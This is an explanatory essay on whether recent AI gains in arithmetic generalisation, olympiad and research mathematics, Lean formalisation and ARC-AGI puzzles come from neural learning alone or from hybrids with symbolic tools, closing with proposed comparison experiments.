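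GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, generated the eight proofs, and the researchers verified them. The proofs cover all four arithmetic tasks and the controller that runs other programs. The machines extracted from that controller correctly simulate every Turing machine with binary input, not just the ten in the experiments.

The proofs apply to the extracted machines. They extend to the original networks only if the networks' memory never enters a pattern that the extraction missed. This seems likely to hold for binary addition, where the extracted machine stopped changing after the first few of 100 runs. It is less certain for decimal multiplication, where the machine was still changing near the 1,870th of 2,000 runs. Someone who needs a guarantee can use the extracted machine instead of the network.

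### Why do transformers have more trouble with length?

Transformers usually don't extend a rule nearly as far. In the work that Papazov and colleagues cite, they reach about two to seven times the training length, even with special number formats, written steps and labels for matching digits. One transformer trained on sums of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Another, trained to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits, got at least 78% of answers right when one number had 20 digits and the other 15.

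Newer results are mixed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers unless matching digits are labeled in the input. More training can also hurt. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), the performance of transformers with standard weight decay on texts longer than those in training peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped considerably.

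*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation of why some learners can handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Suppose a learner reverses a string by storing each symbol under its position number. If its training strings have at most 40 symbols, nothing in the data determines what it should do at position 41. Another learner moves a counter up as it reads the string and down as it outputs the reversal. It has no access to the counter's value, only to the symbol it read when the counter last had that value. Strings two symbols long are enough to show this learner every situation it will ever face.

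Marcus's network had a similar gap in its data, since it never saw a final 1, but here the gap reappears at every new length. He and Wu report a transformer that reversed 40-symbol strings perfectly but did no better than chance by 50 symbols. They trained their own system, which has a hand-designed memory and a learned controller, on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Transformers can also handle much longer strings when position is represented suitably. He and Wu cite one design that marks position with repeating cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13. It copies strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of those four numbers, though copying is much simpler than arithmetic.

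The grid controllers fit this explanation, because they see one symbol at a time and never a position. But their hidden memory could count steps. Papazov and colleagues construct a 14-state machine that matches the expert on every binary sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so the short traces don't rule out this shortcut. Controllers with 22 or 33 memory entries were large enough to implement it, yet five of the six that the researchers trained learned to add 5,000-digit numbers. Gradient descent seems to have a useful bias toward the general rule here, which nobody has fully explained.

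### Which side does this support?

The controllers are evidence against the view that gradient descent can learn only approximate rules. They learned a working set of states from examples that included neither the expert's hidden states nor any indication of when to carry. For the extracted machines, we have proof that the rule is exact.

These networks and their datasets are tiny, though, and much of the structure is symbolic, so this is not brute-force deep learning. The grid stores symbols perfectly, every action is a discrete choice, and the controller for Turing machines also has movable bookmarks that let it jump between the program and its data. Above all, someone had to know an algorithm to produce the traces. The Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned only from sums and their answers, shows how much harder the task is without traces. It trained on about 200,000 examples of up to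 20 bits and correctly added random 2,000-bit numbers, but failed on sums with long carries.

The experiments therefore support a hybrid in which a learned rule operates on a symbolic memory. A language model that uses its chain of thought as memory has to find the right place in a growing text, whereas the grid controller always receives the relevant symbol as input.

Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no algorithm can learn every such controller from traces whose number and length grow only polynomially with the controller's number of states. The learner sees only the situations that the expert's own moves lead to, and even a small machine can run for a very long time before it reaches a rare instruction. This is a worst case, and schoolbook arithmetic is evidently far from it. But if a procedure's exceptions appear only in very long runs, short traces could leave out the steps that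 handle them.

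## Do today's strongest systems rely on learning alone?

In the grid experiments, a network learned the rule for addition while a symbolic grid outside it held the numbers. Many of the strongest systems of 2026 also combine a network with other software. The software can do part of the reasoning, like the deduction engine in Google DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry. It can be a tool that a language model calls, such as a code interpreter. It can also check finished work, as the proof assistant Lean does.

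The software plays a different role in each system, so removing it would have different effects. AlphaGeometry couldn't derive any facts without its deduction engine. A language model without an interpreter could still calculate in text, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Without Lean, a model could write the same proof, but a person would have to check it.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

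AlphaGeometry (2024) proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It receives a problem in a formal language and then works in a loop:

1. The deduction engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new.
2. If the engine gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point or line.
3. The engine adds it to the figure and starts deducing again.

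Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. An engine whose rules compare pairs of triangles may get stuck, because the figure contains only one. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then deduces that triangles ABD and ACD have the same side lengths, since AB = AC, BD = CD and both contain AD. Their corresponding angles are therefore equal, including those at B and C.

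AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine also produced the training data for its language model. Google DeepMind ran the engine on random figures and picked out points that a proof needed but its conclusion did not mention. The language model trained on about 100 million of these synthetic examples, with no human proofs, and learned to propose such points. The full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 14.

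AlphaProof (2024) works on other branches of mathematics and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Belle and Marcus say its structure appears similar, with a language model feeding into a search through formal proofs. The network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers 2m and 2n is even, the network has to name a whole number whose double is 2m + 2n. If it proposes m + n, one step of algebra shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) and finishes the proof. If it proposes m + 1, Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal is 2m + 2n = 2(m + 1), which is false unless n is 1. The search then has to abandon this branch and try another. Lean checks the proofs, and training rewards the network for complete ones, so Lean is also part of how the network learns.

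At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares this result with the level of the world's best high-school students. The models worked without a deduction engine. They read the problems in English, so nobody had to translate them, and within the contest's time limit they wrote proofs in ordinary prose, which people graded.

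This is good evidence that a network can do olympiad-level reasoning without symbolic software during the exam. It is weaker evidence that the network learned to do so without such software, because developers can use an interpreter or proof checker during training to determine automatically which of a model's attempts to reward.

A checker becomes more valuable as proofs get longer. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never complete 1,000 steps correctly. If software rejects every wrong step and the network tries again, it needs about 1,010 attempts on average (1/0.99 per step), and every step in the finished proof is correct. Even with 10% accuracy, about 10,000 attempts would be enough. These estimates are optimistic, because a valid step can still lead nowhere, as m + 1 did. But a checker can turn an unreliable network into a reliable prover by using more computation.

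Lean's guarantee covers the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal statement omits "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof of the wrong statement.

### The mathematics of 2026

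djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a further breakdown by djbinder, which covers 95 problems from the top 300. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these in 2026, and people alone resolved the other seven.

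Counterexamples, which can require more searching than reasoning, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The figure of 88 includes both work by AI alone and work by AI with people. In the most famous case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's internal Claude models and on 20 November 2026 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Alpöge and Claude posted a Lean proof, which passed checking in under 48 hours.

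The math results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 come closer to showing what a model can do on its own. An unreleased model produced 372 results on open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on 372, or roughly one in eleven. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

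Lean played a limited part in this. Only 42% of the results, about 156, had a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues.

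So for most of these results, the network produced a proof that Lean did not fully certify. It is harder to say whether the network used Lean or an interpreter along the way, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by experts on Lean, says that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

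People contributed the problems and much of the mathematics behind the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique, which he had recently used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had applied a known idea in new ways, as human mathematicians often do.

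### A proof too long to read

The division of labour was very different for the classification of finite simple groups, because people had already found the proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

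Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company translated this work into Lean. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checked every step.

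The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The Lean proof differs from the published record in 34 noteworthy ways, most substantially in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which it proves by a different route. The work also produced a new result in group theory.

The checker was indispensable in practice here, because someone reading one line per second without a break would need more than 16 months to read the code and would certainly miss mistakes. Avigad and colleagues support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that a rushed effort could do lasting damage. Lean makes the logic trustworthy, but people still have to choose definitions that match what mathematicians mean and that others can build on.

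### What the ARC-AGI puzzles measure

Mathematics has an enormous literature to learn from, but the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests deliberately use unfamiliar problems. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, every shape might fall to the bottom and take the colour of the square it lands on.

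No two ARC-AGI puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules use basic concepts such as movement, counting and sameness. ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that brute-force search can solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize.

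ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games with no instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of possible actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt, so wasted actions lower it.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

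| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window. Suppose a model infers on its twelfth move that a blue tile reverses the controls. If it doesn't write this down, the standard harness loses the information, and the model may waste several moves rediscovering it.

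The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates what follows from this, because the adapted harness supplies memory but no game rules or solver. GPT-6 Astra's run with that harness cost about $19,000 and its best standard run about $26,000, so greater spending doesn't explain the gap.

Memory alone isn't enough for a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. However, Sol's standard scores were about 8% on the semi-private games and 13% on the public ones, and tripling even the higher score gives only about 40%.

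### Models that write their own rules

A harness can also push a model towards symbolic methods. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Schema. Schema has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as an executable program, and test the program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. Once the program fits, the model can try out plans in it without using moves in the real game.

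Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's weights. Together, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99%. These results are some of the best evidence that executable rules help, but they don't isolate the rules' effect. Schema also kept a record of the game, and it used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

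The 2026 contest entries also combine components whose effects are hard to separate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight language model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-2, independent agents write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Reinforcement learning, model compression and faster text generation also contributed, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

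GPT-6 Astra did something similar without Schema. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning actions. In one game, it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in its notes. The model wrote these symbols as text, in a notation nobody had designed for it.

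### AlexNot, a program with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains the examples in an ARC puzzle.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, each with an output grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours. Listing every output cell takes about 1,000 bits. A program of five instructions, each chosen from a menu of 50, takes about 28 bits, so if it reproduces the outputs exactly, it compresses them by a factor of about 35. It also gives an answer for a new grid, which the list does not. Any cells the program gets wrong count against it, so a slightly longer program can score better if it is more accurate.

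AlexNot uses an evolutionary search that changes candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for the basic concepts guide the search towards promising changes. People can read every step of the resulting program.

It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger describe its score as comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost.

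They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the purely neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle contest leaderboard. Faisal gives NVARC's winning score as 24.03%. The 7.5-point difference only roughly measures AlexNot's contribution, because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. Some gain is plausible, since a symbolic search that takes little compute can solve puzzles that a network fails to solve.

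AlexNot is good evidence that symbolic search can be very efficient when its designers know which concepts matter. ARC-AGI-2 suits it unusually well because the test uses only a known set of basic concepts, which people could write into the program. AlexNot's 13.33% is still far below Astra's 95.8%. And a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, so symbolic search wasn't the only inexpensive way to improve on 2025 scores. Case and Danger themselves don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

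### The case that hybrids have won

Marcus sees these developments as support for what he has argued for decades. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, often against hostility. In an interview summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argued that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in the programming tool Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling is enough.

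The argument is strong because companies would have little reason to connect networks to interpreters and proof checkers if larger networks could do everything reliably by themselves. These components also supply what critics had said networks lacked, including variables, exact execution and guaranteed inference. Google DeepMind itself called AlphaGeometry neurosymbolic. It would also be hard to trust 43.1 million lines of AI-written proof if Lean had not checked them.

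Belle and Marcus add that companies don't always acknowledge the role of symbolic tools, so people credit language models with reasoning powers that partly come from the tools. This complaint is fair for any score reported without a description of the setup, but it applies less well to the 2025 olympiad proofs, which the models wrote in prose.

Marcus leaves the matter open. He calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key question, and regrets how little outsiders know about how the system works. In the interview, he expected the remaining breakthroughs, such as inducing structured representations from raw data, to take at least a decade. Astra's notes on unfamiliar games are already an example of such induction, although the games are far simpler than the real world.

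### The case that learning was enough

Defenders of deep learning reply that a learned model can write and use symbols without having any built in, as people do on paper. Someone who multiplies two long numbers with a pencil depends on written digits. We don't conclude that their brain needs a built-in multiplication unit or that their schooling failed, because learning to use notation well is part of intelligence.

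On this view, the network does the hard part. A Python interpreter cannot solve an ARC puzzle until it is given a program to run, and Lean does not identify which lemmas are worth proving. The same general model can write a proof, a program or private shorthand for a game, all of which it learned to do from data. In AlphaGeometry, by contrast, engineers wrote the rules of geometry and fixed the order in which the language model and the symbolic engine take turns. The move from specialised engines to general models that choose their own tools looks a lot like another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

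The comparison with paper fits some of this software better than the rest. Paper stores symbols but doesn't do anything with them. The adapted ARC harness is similar, since it mainly preserves what the model has already worked out. But an interpreter runs code, and Lean checks proofs and catches every invalid step. If a system needs either of these tools to be reliable, the network isn't enough by itself in the most demanding sense of "enough", even if it learned to use them unaided.

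Both readings can therefore be right about the same system. The remaining dispute is whether the symbolic machinery is necessary or just saves effort.

### Does a Python interpreter count?

Belle and Marcus doubt this because they compare the interpreter with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Suppose four guests have to sit in a row, with Ann not next to Ben and Cara not at either end. The model only has to state these conditions for a SAT solver to find a seating. If it uses Python instead, it might write a program that tries all 24 orders. The interpreter runs this program exactly, but the model has to supply the method.

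Python fits the usual definition of symbolic structure, which is a reason to count it, although an interpreter adds no method of reasoning of its own. A Python program can also call a SAT solver, which does have such a method, so the distinction isn't sharp.

Belle and Marcus sometimes apply the term "neurosymbolic" much more broadly than this. They describe AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as very much in the spirit of neurosymbolic modelling because its design includes geometric constraints. By that standard, it would be hard to find a successful system that counted against their view. It is more useful to identify which component stored the information, which chose the method and which checked the answer than to argue over the label.

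### Comparisons that would decide

The most direct test would give the same model the same unfamiliar problems in several setups, adding one component at a time:

| Setup | What the added component provides |
|---|---|
| Model with a fresh start on each request | |
| The same, with its notes and earlier reasoning | Memory |
| The same, with a code interpreter | Exact execution |
| The same, with a proof checker or other automatic test | Detection of errors |

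Every setup should have the same total compute budget, including the compute used to run the tools. Otherwise, a model with an interpreter might do better just because it made more attempts. The model without tools could use its budget to reason for longer, or to solve each problem several times and compare the answers.

If the model without tools caught up as its budget grew, the tools would be a convenience, but if it stayed behind on long problems at any budget, that would be strong evidence for Marcus's view. The ARC Prize results already come close to such a test for memory, because the adapted harness did better at lower cost. The evidence for interpreters and checkers is weaker. Schema combined several changes at once, and the earlier comparison on school maths, where code gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no advantage, used problems that were too easy to show much.

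Removing a tool at test time doesn't remove its influence on training. To measure that influence, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same budget, one with rewards from interpreters and proof checkers and one without, and then test both without tools. This would be expensive, but of these comparisons, only this one could show whether a network can learn to reason this well without symbolic software at any stage.

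Another useful experiment would be to give a general language model AlphaGeometry's deduction engine as an optional tool. If the model did as well as AlphaGeometry with the same amount of compute, the fixed loop would be unnecessary, though the engine might still be needed. Testing each setup on altered versions of the same problems, such as ARC games with different colours or controls, would help answer Marcus's question about robustness.
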